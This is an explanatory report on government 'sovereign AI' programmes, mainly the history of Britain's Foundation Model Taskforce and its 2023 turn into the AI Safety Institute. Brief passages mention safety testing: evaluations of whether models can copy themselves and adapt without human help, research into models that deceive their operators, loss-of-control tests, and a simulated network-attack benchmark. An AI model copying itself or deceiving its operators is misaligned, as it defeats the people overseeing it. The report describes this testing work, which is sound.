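# Government programmes to build national capability in frontier AI models, and the security case for them

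## What a national capability in frontier models consists of

A national capability in frontier AI models is a state's ability to build, run or reliably use the most capable AI models of the day. Since 2023, governments have set up taskforces, investment funds and subsidised computing projects to acquire that ability, often under the name "sovereign AI". They justify the spending on grounds of economic growth and security. Frontier models are foundation models, which a developer trains on very large and varied data and others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so a model at the frontier can be well behind it a year later.

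Few countries are home to a company that makes frontier models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call those countries "producer states" (in practice the United States and China) and the rest, which rely on them to varying degrees, "dependent states". The two producer states have about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is a strategy paper for the better-placed dependent states, or "middle powers", which it describes as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops.

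### From training data to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. The stages matter for national policy because a state can control one without controlling any of the others.

Developers start by collecting and cleaning data, mostly text and images from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected processing units, and software adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Both the chips and the work done on them are called compute. The final weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough chips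 to load it can run the model.

A newly pre-trained model has broad knowledge but often responds poorly, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material for a language, field or task. The report gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning needs much less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or filters that block harmful requests.

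Running the finished model to answer a request, called inference, also takes compute. Recent models need more per request than older ones because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Chips that served a whole ministry with an older model may serve only a few departments with a newer one.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model file and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can change the model, reprice it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, and can't then recall the copies or see what people do with them. Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model.

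### Five things a government can mean by "capability"

A minister who promises national AI capability may mean that the country will be able to train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, run a model on machines it controls, use a foreign model under a secured right of access, or test models competently. Each requires the government to buy quite different things. A health ministry, for example, might want a model to read hospital records that are confidential by law and mostly in the national language, and to pick out diagnoses, drug histories and missed follow-up appointments.

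Training a model from scratch is the most demanding option, because the state needs data, chips, power and people who know how to do it. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 from scratch. According to CNAS, pre-training took about 73 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, later increased to 1,536, which is a small run by frontier standards, as the figures above show. A health ministry using such a model would have weights that no foreign company or government could revoke. But outsiders could still prevent the state from training a successor by cutting off its supply of chips, and the existing model would become outdated. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) notes that US firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The ministry would also need to adapt the general model to hospital notes after the initial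 training.

Most governments that want a model of their own skip pre-training and adapt an existing model. A ministry, for example, downloads published weights, strips names and addresses from a few hundred thousand records, and fine-tunes the model on them. This requires a modest number of chips and some engineers. No one can take back the downloaded weights, but the developer can stop publishing new ones, or a government can intervene. Woodward and Rogoyski treat open weights as a hedge against losing access to closed models, but they also note reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If a model-producing country regulates which open models its own firms and its allies may use, those allies still depend on its decisions. The ministry's model also inherits the base model's faults, including any that nobody has found yet.

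Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and the Canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta, even though Apertus performs below the frontier as a general model. CNAS adds that every from-scratch sovereign model it tracks lags far behind the frontier. That gap may not matter much for a narrow job, but it will matter for work that needs the best available reasoning.

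Holding the weights doesn't determine where the model runs. Suppose the ministry runs its fine-tuned model on rented servers in the capital that an American cloud company operates. Chatham House explains that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to give access to data they store, in the United States or abroad. The patients' records are therefore within reach of a foreign court order even though they are stored in the country. Lawyers would say two principles of jurisdiction overlap here, one based on territory and the other on the company's nationality.

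US companies commonly run data centres in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and looked for the operator of each. US companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by investment value, which the study used as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. These shares are uncertain because no operator could be identified for more than half of the projects, but they still show that a data centre on national soil is not necessarily under national control.

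To run the model on machines it controls, the ministry needs its own chips or those of a domestic operator, plus the building, electricity and staff. A foreign government could then still block spare parts and new chips, but it couldn't immediately stop the ministry from using the model. Confidential computing is a partial alternative, which CNAS (2026) describes as a technique that lets a government fine-tune and query a model on a cloud company's machines without exposing the data to the company. However, the company can still end the service.

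A secured right to a foreign model looks like the cheapest of the five options, and it is the only one that can give a dependent state's doctors a frontier model. But the state owns only a contract, which may not protect its access. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) gives the example of Britain's health service, where hospital AI tools need updates, data connections and adjustments that a foreign provider could restrict or modify without warning. Leicht's *import imperatives*, an essay on what importing countries should negotiate for, sorts the danger into levels. A supplier may gradually raise prices or offer a weaker version. It may ration supply because it wants the chips for its own training runs or its home market. Or the exporting side may cut off access entirely. Being able to switch vendors helps with the first problem but does little against a cut-off.

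Leicht doesn't count an ordinary API account as a secured right, because the supplier sets the terms and the customer can seldom enforce them. He proposes a framework agreement between a government and a developer, tied to data centres, with capabilities negotiated for the state and guarantees for private firms. The memoranda of understanding that Britain has signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and others are non-binding and fall well short of that.

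Even a good contract with a supplier does not bind the supplier's government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company withdrew them worldwide, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence institute. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A ministry that uses such a model to read records therefore needs a plan for losing access to it.

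A national capability also includes testing, which is easy to overlook because it produces no model. A health ministry, for example, has to find out whether a model invents diagnoses, performs worse in the national language than in English, or can be tricked into revealing patients' details. For that it needs skilled staff, compute, and a set of records for which doctors already know the right answers. A developer's published scores are not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

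Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work at national scale. It lists over 100 technical staff, its own computing resources and priority access to top models, and says it has tested more than 30 advanced systems. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how far Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could get through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off.

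A developer can end a state's ability to test a closed model by withdrawing consent, unless a law obliges it to give access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a state with enough chips can test the model without permission. A state that loses access keeps its staff and methods, but they are not much use without a model to test.

### Sovereign AI, layer by layer

Governments call all of this "sovereign AI". CNAS acknowledges that the term still has no consensus definition, and defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Compute, models and data are also the three layers of its index.

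CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it passes three tests. First, it must have material government support, which means both a documented instrument, such as a law or a contract, and a real contribution, such as money, land or chips. Second, it must have sovereign intent, meaning a stated aim to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for security, the economy, or language and culture. Third, it must be large enough. Where the budget is public, this means at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset, and where it isn't, inclusion depends on a judgement about scale. Infrastructure must be physically located in the country or region, but a model need not be if public funding goes directly to it.

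CNAS also labels how a country obtained its model. "Trained from scratch" means that the project produced new base weights; "fine-tuned" and several related labels cover adaptation; "deployed" means that nobody has disclosed any modification. The index leaves out pure regulation and routine purchases of API access, so it covers the first three of the five capabilities. Buying access to a frontier model doesn't count, even on good terms. An institute that only tests models fits none of the layers, though a dataset built for testing could.

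These rules are sensible for counting projects, but they don't measure control, and CNAS doesn't claim that they do. The index includes both the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud and Apertus, which are sovereign in very different senses. Oracle, an American company, operates the Abu Dhabi cloud on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the cloud is sovereign mainly because government data stays in the emirate. With Apertus, the sovereign part is the model.

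Others define sovereignty differently. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites a distinction from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI: data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, cloud sovereignty concerns where data is hosted and who controls access, and digital sovereignty is the broader control of information systems. Chatham House defines sovereign AI as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, which a country could arguably do without owning any chips. South Korea's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part depending on a foreign company or government. The Trump administration offers to help partners build "sovereign AI" with American technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the partners then choose the configuration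 and the rules, while the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or control.

Singh and Sengupta, who write in a personal capacity from the consultancy Accenture, try to put a number on it, and their formula shows rather neatly why the word alone settles nothing. They add a fourth pillar, norms (local languages, values and priorities), score each pillar from 0 to 1, and take a weighted sum:

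S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D, C, M and N stand for data, compute, models and norms, and the weights w add up to one. The government chooses the weights because they express policy priorities. For example, a state that scores 0.9 on data, 0.8 on compute, 0.1 on models and 0.9 on norms has a sovereignty score of 0.675 with equal weights. If models get 0.7 of the weight and the others get 0.1 each, its score drops to 0.33. Both scores are correct for their weights, so to assess a claim that a country has "sovereign AI", a reader needs to know which layer it refers to and who could still withdraw that layer. No country can realistically score 1, since Chatham House concludes that complete self-sufficiency is impossible even for the United States and China.

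### Programmes, regulators and safety institutes

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that AI policy now includes government investment in capacity of their own as well as regulation. A capability programme is a government body, fund or project that makes such investments, paying for chips, staff, data or shares in companies so that the country can build, run or use advanced models. A regulator, by contrast, has legal authority over what others do. It can require a hospital to show that a diagnostic tool works, forbid the tool or fine the supplier without owning any AI itself.

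A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and researches safeguards. It needs engineers and compute, as a capability programme does, and examines other organisations' products, as a regulator does, which is one reason people confuse the three. But its purpose is not to give the country a model, and it usually can't compel developers to act. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, aimed at informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their security. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that voluntary system and declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A statute could give the testers a legal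 right to examine models without developers' consent, at least for developers that British law can reach.

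## April 2023: Britain sets up a taskforce to build sovereign AI models

AISI, which tests models for the British government today, grew out of a capability programme. In March 2023 ministers promised a taskforce to advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in foundation models. On 24 April they named it the Foundation Model Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. Within months its focus shifted from building models to testing them. By then its supporters had made many of the arguments that supporters of later programmes would repeat, but they had not settled whether Britain should train its own model.

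### The "BritGPT" debate

The idea reached ministers from the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government. At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a foundation model trained mainly on text). In December, the council sent ministers a memo urging them to build national capability in such models, according to its paper *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023).

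Two council members made the case in public on 22 February 2023, in a session recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The press soon called the proposed public model "BritGPT". Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms group BT, told MPs that the large American and Chinese technology companies had been buying up start-ups and expertise for ten years or more. He thought Britain still ranked third in the world for AI and had the people to build language models. Without investment, he said, it would fall behind in areas such as cyber-security and healthcare, and would hand control to companies that already owned the cloud.

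Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, conceded that Britain was not going to compete with Google and Microsoft, but she wanted a sovereign language model because of what it could do with the health service's records. She argued that ChatGPT had learned from the whole internet, errors included, whereas a model trained on NHS data would learn from records that doctors broadly trust. She asked whether Britain really wanted to rely on foreign technology for something so powerful, and added that the intelligence services were interested too. She didn't ask for public money. "The money is out there", she said, but the project lacked the government's backing.

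For Nigel Shadbolt of the University of Oxford, another reason was that university researchers needed to be able to test these systems as hard as the companies' own researchers do, but had no dependable supply of compute. He had seen an earlier version of the argument in the 1980s, when Britain set up the Alvey programme in response to Japan's plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. Britain still had its own computer makers then, such as ICL.

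At the same session, Hugh Milward of Microsoft described the alternative. He said companies like his make "Lego blocks" that other firms build into products for their own customers, so a country that wants the benefits should invest in digital skills and keep its regulation friendly to business. Microsoft had just put billions of dollars into OpenAI and had an obvious interest in that answer. But the argument can be judged apart from that interest, because a hospital gains from a good model wherever it comes from.

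Other critics doubted that Britain could afford the attempt. An article in The Conversation that March called sovereign capability a laudable objective but said it "may be a stretch", because most language models came from Silicon Valley companies that could pay the millions of dollars for training. The dispute continued after the taskforce ended. Members of the House of Lords later called for a sovereign model for the public sector, and in late 2024 the Oxford machine-learning researcher Lionel Tarassenko, by then a peer, dismissed a bespoke one as "pointless", The Stack reported.

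The two sides disagreed less in substance than their slogans suggested. Hall's hospital model could have been adapted from an existing model, although that was a weaker option in early 2023 than it is now, because open-source language models were only just emerging and, as the AI Council pointed out, still took resources to host. Shadbolt needed compute and skilled staff for his purpose, but he could have pursued it with other people's models. Only Joseph's worry about control really supports building a British base model, since a foreign developer would still control the next version of any model Britain adapted. The witnesses had therefore made a good case for some public capability, but a much weaker one for a rival to ChatGPT.

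### A security paper and a Budget

Ministers took up the proposal in the Integrated Review Refresh, which updated a 2021 review of security, defence, development and foreign policy and came out on 13 March 2023, according to RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh*. The Refresh listed the taskforce under the heading "Generate strategic advantage", and defined strategic advantage as Britain's ability, relative to its competitors, to achieve its objectives.

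The government reasoned roughly that science and technology are a source of national power, that other states are investing in them, and that Britain's position is under challenge. It should therefore choose the technologies that matter most and secure access to each one. It chose five: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology. For each it promised "assured access" under a scheme called "own, collaborate, access", in which Britain may own a technology, develop it with others or secure the use of someone else's. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard had shown how powerful foundation models could be, so a new taskforce of government and industry experts would "advance UK sovereign capability" in them and advise ministers directly.

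This security argument concerns Britain's rank among competing states. The passage on the taskforce mentions no enemy, attack or interrupted supply that a British model would guard against. The government also did not decide between owning, collaborating and securing access. The taskforce could have trained a model, joined an ally's project or signed a good contract with OpenAI, and in each case claimed to be fulfilling its brief.

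The compute money came two days later, in the Budget of 15 March. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, committed around £900 million to carry out the recommendations of an independent study, the Future of Compute Review, as Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* reported. The money would pay for an exascale computer, which performs at least a billion billion operations per second, and an AI Research Resource, which would supply computing power to AI researchers. Only one exascale computer was known to exist at the time, in the United States. The review had found that AI researchers immediately needed large amounts of compute built on specialised chips to stay internationally competitive, according to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget*, a lawyers' summary.

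The £900 million commitment was less firm than it sounded. A week after the Budget, an MP asked which department would pay and when. The science minister, George Freeman (2023), replied in *ICT*, a written parliamentary answer, that the government would invest "in the region of" that sum, subject to approval of a business case, with the first investments that year and further details "in due course". The Budget document's list of costed decisions includes a prize for AI research, at £5 million a year for two years, but not the supercomputer. The most likely explanation is that the Treasury expected the money to come from capital budgets it had already planned, though Freeman's answer doesn't confirm this.

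It was also unclear how much of the money was for AI. In *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, supercomputing researchers including Peter Coveney couldn't tell whether the government planned a separate AI project or just meant that an exascale machine full of graphics processors would suit AI better than the existing machines. They had reason to be wary, because in 2010 the research council in charge had announced that Britain would have no national supercomputer after 2012. UKRI, the state research funder, later cleared up part of the confusion in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, which named Edinburgh as the preferred site for the exascale machine and described the AI resource as separate. The exascale machine was meant for research of every kind, including simulations of the physical world, so a large part of the £900 million would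 not go towards training language models.

### The mandate of 24 April

Six weeks after the security paper, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, they asked it to ensure "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, where it would start its first pilots within six months. It would also help steer the £900 million for compute towards foundation models.

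The taskforce would report directly to Sunak and Donelan, which was unusual for a new body with a modest budget. An expert chair would be appointed in the summer. Until then, Matt Clifford, chair of the government's research agency ARIA, would advise the two ministers on setting the taskforce up. Because he was only an adviser, the taskforce had no leader for its first weeks, although it already had money and a mandate.

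The ministers focused mainly on economic growth. They cited a prediction that foundation models would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade, and research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. They said the technology could also speed up diagnosis and drug discovery, and give teachers more time to teach. They said much less about security, which Sunak mentioned briefly alongside healthcare. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, said in a supporting quotation that the funding would help protect national security.

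Both economic figures are about adopting AI, so they would be equally accurate if every British hospital and school used an American model. An economic case for owning a model needs a further argument, such as that profits and skilled jobs would otherwise go abroad or that a foreign supplier would overcharge. Hall had come close to making this argument in February, when she warned the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Britain without sovereign capability would become "a service industry country". The MP Graham Stringer was sceptical that either adopting or owning AI models would produce growth. He said that offices and universities were full of computers, yet it was very hard to find any effect on economic growth. Hall replied that she was not an economist, and Shadbolt said that the usual measures may miss much of the value.

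The announcement was just as vague about what the taskforce would make. Its title promised to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, but ministers did not commit in it to training a model. Engadget's *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI* nonetheless reported that Britain aimed to rival models like ChatGPT. Donelan, however, said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. In a comment published by UKAuthority, Adrian Smith, director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also supported sovereign AI on condition that it was open to proper scrutiny.

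### What £100 million could buy

The best model the taskforce could have tried to match was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. OpenAI didn't publish its costs, but *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates them at between $40 million and $800 million, depending on what is counted. The taskforce's £100 million was worth about $124.5 million at the time, according to Engadget, which is about three times the lowest estimate and less than a sixth of the highest.

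The lowest estimate covers only the final training run, and only the electricity and the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. The hardware part is

hardware cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The figure 0.14 is the rate, in powers of ten per year, at which newer chips improve on the performance that a given sum buys. It means that a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each for 90 days. The chips are worth $200 million, but the formula charges the run with only about $16 million, because the developer still has them afterwards.

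Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4. This adds the compute for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, plus the pay of researchers and engineers, including their shares in the company. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total and hardware for 47 to 64 per cent. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $90 million on this basis, so those shares imply a total between $140 million and $190 million.

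| What the estimate for GPT-4 covers | Cost | What £100 million would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of hardware value and energy, final run only | $40 million | About three times the cost |
| Loss of hardware value, whole development | $90 million | About 1.4 times the cost |
| Hardware, energy and staff, whole development (implied by the shares) | $140–190 million | About 65 to 90 per cent |
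| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million | About 16 per cent |

These figures are all estimates from public information, and none includes the data-centre building or the purchase of training data. The low end of the range was the least relevant to the taskforce, because only a developer that already owns the chips, and has other work for them later, pays so little for a run. The taskforce owned no chips, and if it had rented them, the method based on cloud rental prices is a fairer guide, with results about twice as high on average. If it had bought them, it would have needed most of the £900 million, which the government had promised largely for other purposes and had not yet approved. The £100 million also had to pay for the pilots in public services.

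The £100 million looks more sensible next to the cost estimates available when ministers set it. In its April briefing, the AI Council cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. At those prices, £100 million would have paid for at least ten training runs. It was a reasonable budget for a decent model some way behind the frontier, but it could not have kept Britain at the frontier, where training costs kept rising steeply. Ministers called the sum "initial", so they may have expected to add more.

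### The vaccine precedent

Ministers said they had modelled the taskforce on the successful COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. In May 2020 the government put Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, in charge of finding vaccines, and she reported directly to the prime minister. Her team ordered doses from several competing companies before trials had shown whether any of the vaccines worked. In December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to start giving people a fully tested vaccine.

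The outside chair was the easiest part to copy, but people who know how companies build foundation models have often invested in them. The UK government (2023) appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June and required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Biotechnology raises the same problem, but the AI taskforce was also supposed to help shape the safety of products in which its chair might have had a stake.

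Direct access to the prime minister also carried over, at least on paper. Such access helps most when a body needs quick decisions on large sums. The large sum here was the compute budget, and the taskforce's role was to see that others invested it well. Even with the chair's access to the prime minister, the supercomputer would still have to wait for a business case.

The comparison with vaccines starts to fail on early purchase from several suppliers. Bingham's team bought a range of vaccines because any of them might not work. If five vaccines each have an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent, so a buyer should order all five and accept that some of the money will be wasted. By April 2023 nobody needed this insurance for language models, because GPT-4 worked and anyone could try it. A buyer didn't know which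 company would have the best model in two years, but an early order would not have resolved that uncertainty. Dealing with several suppliers would still have been worthwhile, but as protection against a price rise.

The vaccine companies also wanted a buyer. They faced large bills for trials and factories before they could sell any doses, and governments were the natural customers. The leading AI companies had less need of a government buyer. Milward told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Microsoft was looking at building OpenAI's technology into Word, Excel and its cloud services, which businesses all over the world already paid for. An order of £100 million, spread over several suppliers, would not have changed what such companies built. Britain could bargain better by offering access to NHS data and by making the whole public sector an early customer. But a government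 contract could have been decisive for smaller British companies, and the plan to use procurement to create opportunities for "domestic innovation" seems to have been meant for them.

A vaccine order ends once the doses are in a warehouse, and a vaccine that prevents serious illness this winter will mostly still do so next winter, even if a new variant makes an update worthwhile. A frontier model, by contrast, loses its place at the frontier as soon as a rival releases a better one. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total hardware cost of developing a model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, over three and a half years. A government that had paid to match GPT-3 would have needed more than twenty times as much to match GPT-4. Keeping up requires a permanent budget, but a taskforce is temporary by design.

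Vaccine development also has a clear end point, because a trial shows whether a vaccine works and a regulator then approves or rejects it. Apart from the six-month deadline for pilots, ministers' April announcement included no comparable test by which an outsider could judge whether the AI taskforce had succeeded.

The AI Council proposed a better-fitting precedent that same month. The United States set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, when it feared losing its early lead in aviation to the European powers at war. NACA didn't build aircraft, but by the Second World War it was testing each new one before deployment, in wind tunnels and in flight at Langley Field in Virginia, and helping manufacturers solve the problems that pilots ran into. The council suggested a similar British "proving ground" for AI, where engineers and scientists would test private companies'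 models and work with the companies on the faults.

A proving ground doesn't have to pay for a new model each time the frontier advances, but it must keep its tests up to date. It also needs access to the models. Many of the aircraft that NACA tested were meant for the US military, so manufacturers had good reason to provide them. In April 2023, Britain was not an important customer of OpenAI or Google and had no law requiring them to give it access.

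## June to November 2023: the taskforce turns from building models to testing them

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed what AI could do for the British economy, and then he surprised them by asking about the dangers. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release.

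On 12 June, Sunak announced that the three companies had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He also counted the taskforce's whole £100 million as AI safety money, and said no other government was dedicating as much. Seven weeks earlier, ministers had earmarked the same £100 million for infrastructure and public-sector procurement.

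The UK government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June. In the press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the international AI safety summit that Britain would host that year. It still expected the taskforce to help build British capabilities in foundation models as well. The taskforce officially kept both jobs until November, but nearly all the people it announced joined for the safety work.

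### Hiring the testers

When Hogarth arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate in April to join. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its researchers' combined experience of frontier AI had grown from three years to fifty in eleven weeks. The total reached 150 years by the end of October. This is an odd measure of growth because it rises with every senior hire, whether or not the team has tested anything, but it does show how few people in the department had worked on these models.

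Recruitment was hard. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted that it couldn't match industry pay and hoped to attract researchers with its mission instead. Some did come from the leading companies, including Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI.

The September report also announced that the Foundation Model Taskforce would become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth explained the change by saying that more capable models could increase the threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. He described the taskforce's mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. That was much narrower than the "sovereign capabilities" and broad adoption that ministers had asked for in April.

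The taskforce formally kept its old jobs. In a statement on 19 September, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, gave it the tasks of developing safety research, strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses for frontier models in the public sector (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

The taskforce's advisory board reflected the new priority. Three of its first seven members held national-security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, were AI researchers. Only Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, represented people who might use the models in public services.

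The taskforce also relied heavily on outsiders. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, studied how AI might change cyber-attacks, and Apollo Research looked for models that deceive their operators. By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partners, including the British AI company Faculty.

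The researchers first used the computing infrastructure of the data-science team in Downing Street. The taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips and the first component of the AI Research Resource. It planned to use the machine for safety experiments, such as large studies of how models work internally.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

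The access that Sunak announced in June was still unsettled in October. The taskforce wrote in its first report that the companies had already committed to "deep model access", but wrote in its second that it was working with them to secure that access.

The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists ten countries and the European Union, along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and France's Mistral. It does not list China or any Chinese developer.

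The statement is much softer than later accounts of it. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and acknowledged that someone should assess new models before and after release. Governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The statement does not commit any company to giving a particular model to a particular government by a particular date.

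A week later, ministers reported in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the companies had agreed to "support" independent testing of the next iteration of their models and had committed to working with Britain on testing before release. The following February, Hogarth (2024) described the promise in even firmer terms in *AI Safety Institute*, writing that the companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release.

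The chair's statement also gives the main role to the governments of the countries where developers build their models. For most of the companies present, that meant the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Another clause keeps governments responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, and Britain's claim to test American models had to rest largely on that clause.

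### The division of 2 November

On the same day, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), divided the taskforce's work as follows.

| Part of the taskforce | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Safety research and evaluation of models | AISI |
| Research team, chair and advisory board | AISI |
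| Funding at the 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade | AISI, provided it could show a continuing need |
| Finding new uses for AI in the public sector | DSIT, as a policy function |
| Strengthening Britain's AI capabilities | DSIT, as a policy function |

AISI also got priority use of the AI Research Resource. The taskforce had been part of DSIT, so the work was divided within one department, but unevenly. Markson (2023) reported the split the next day in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, and described the retained functions just as the founding paper does. Neither account mentions a chair, a team or a budget for those functions.

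The institute's functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its first tests would cover misuse by criminals or hostile states, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. DSIT said the institute was "not a regulator", would never declare a system safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

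### Why a state might need to test models itself

A week before the launch, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, set out the security argument for the new institute. He argued that advanced AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and that only states have the power and legitimacy to keep their citizens safe. To judge these dangers, a state must be able to measure them, which requires its own experts and access to the models. It can't leave the job to the developers, who compete to build the best models quickest and would be "marking their own homework". He concluded that Britain should build the ability to test first, and legislate when it understands more.

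This security argument differs from the one in March, which concerned Britain's rank among competing states. A country could fully accept the later argument without wanting to own a model.

AISI found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and 50 per cent by 2025. A minister can use a trend like that to decide how much to spend on defending hospitals' computers. A single developer would struggle to produce it, because it requires comparable tests of rivals' models over several years.

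However, such results are limited evidence of safety, because the danger also depends on who uses a model and for what. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that tests of a foundation model reveal little about the safety of a product built on it. Small later changes to a product can alter its behaviour and override safety features, so the model that AISI examined may differ from the one the public gets. DSIT conceded part of this in the founding paper, warning that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a system's capabilities.

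Sunak also suggested it was too early to legislate, asking how Parliament could write laws that make sense for something the government didn't yet fully understand. That conclusion doesn't follow, because governments often handle this problem by putting the burden of proof on the producer. A drug regulator doesn't need to know before trials whether a new compound is safe, since it can require the company to run them and refuse approval if the evidence is poor. Limited understanding is a good reason not to write detailed technical limits into law, but a poor reason not to require companies to give testers access, since the government would gain that understanding through testing.

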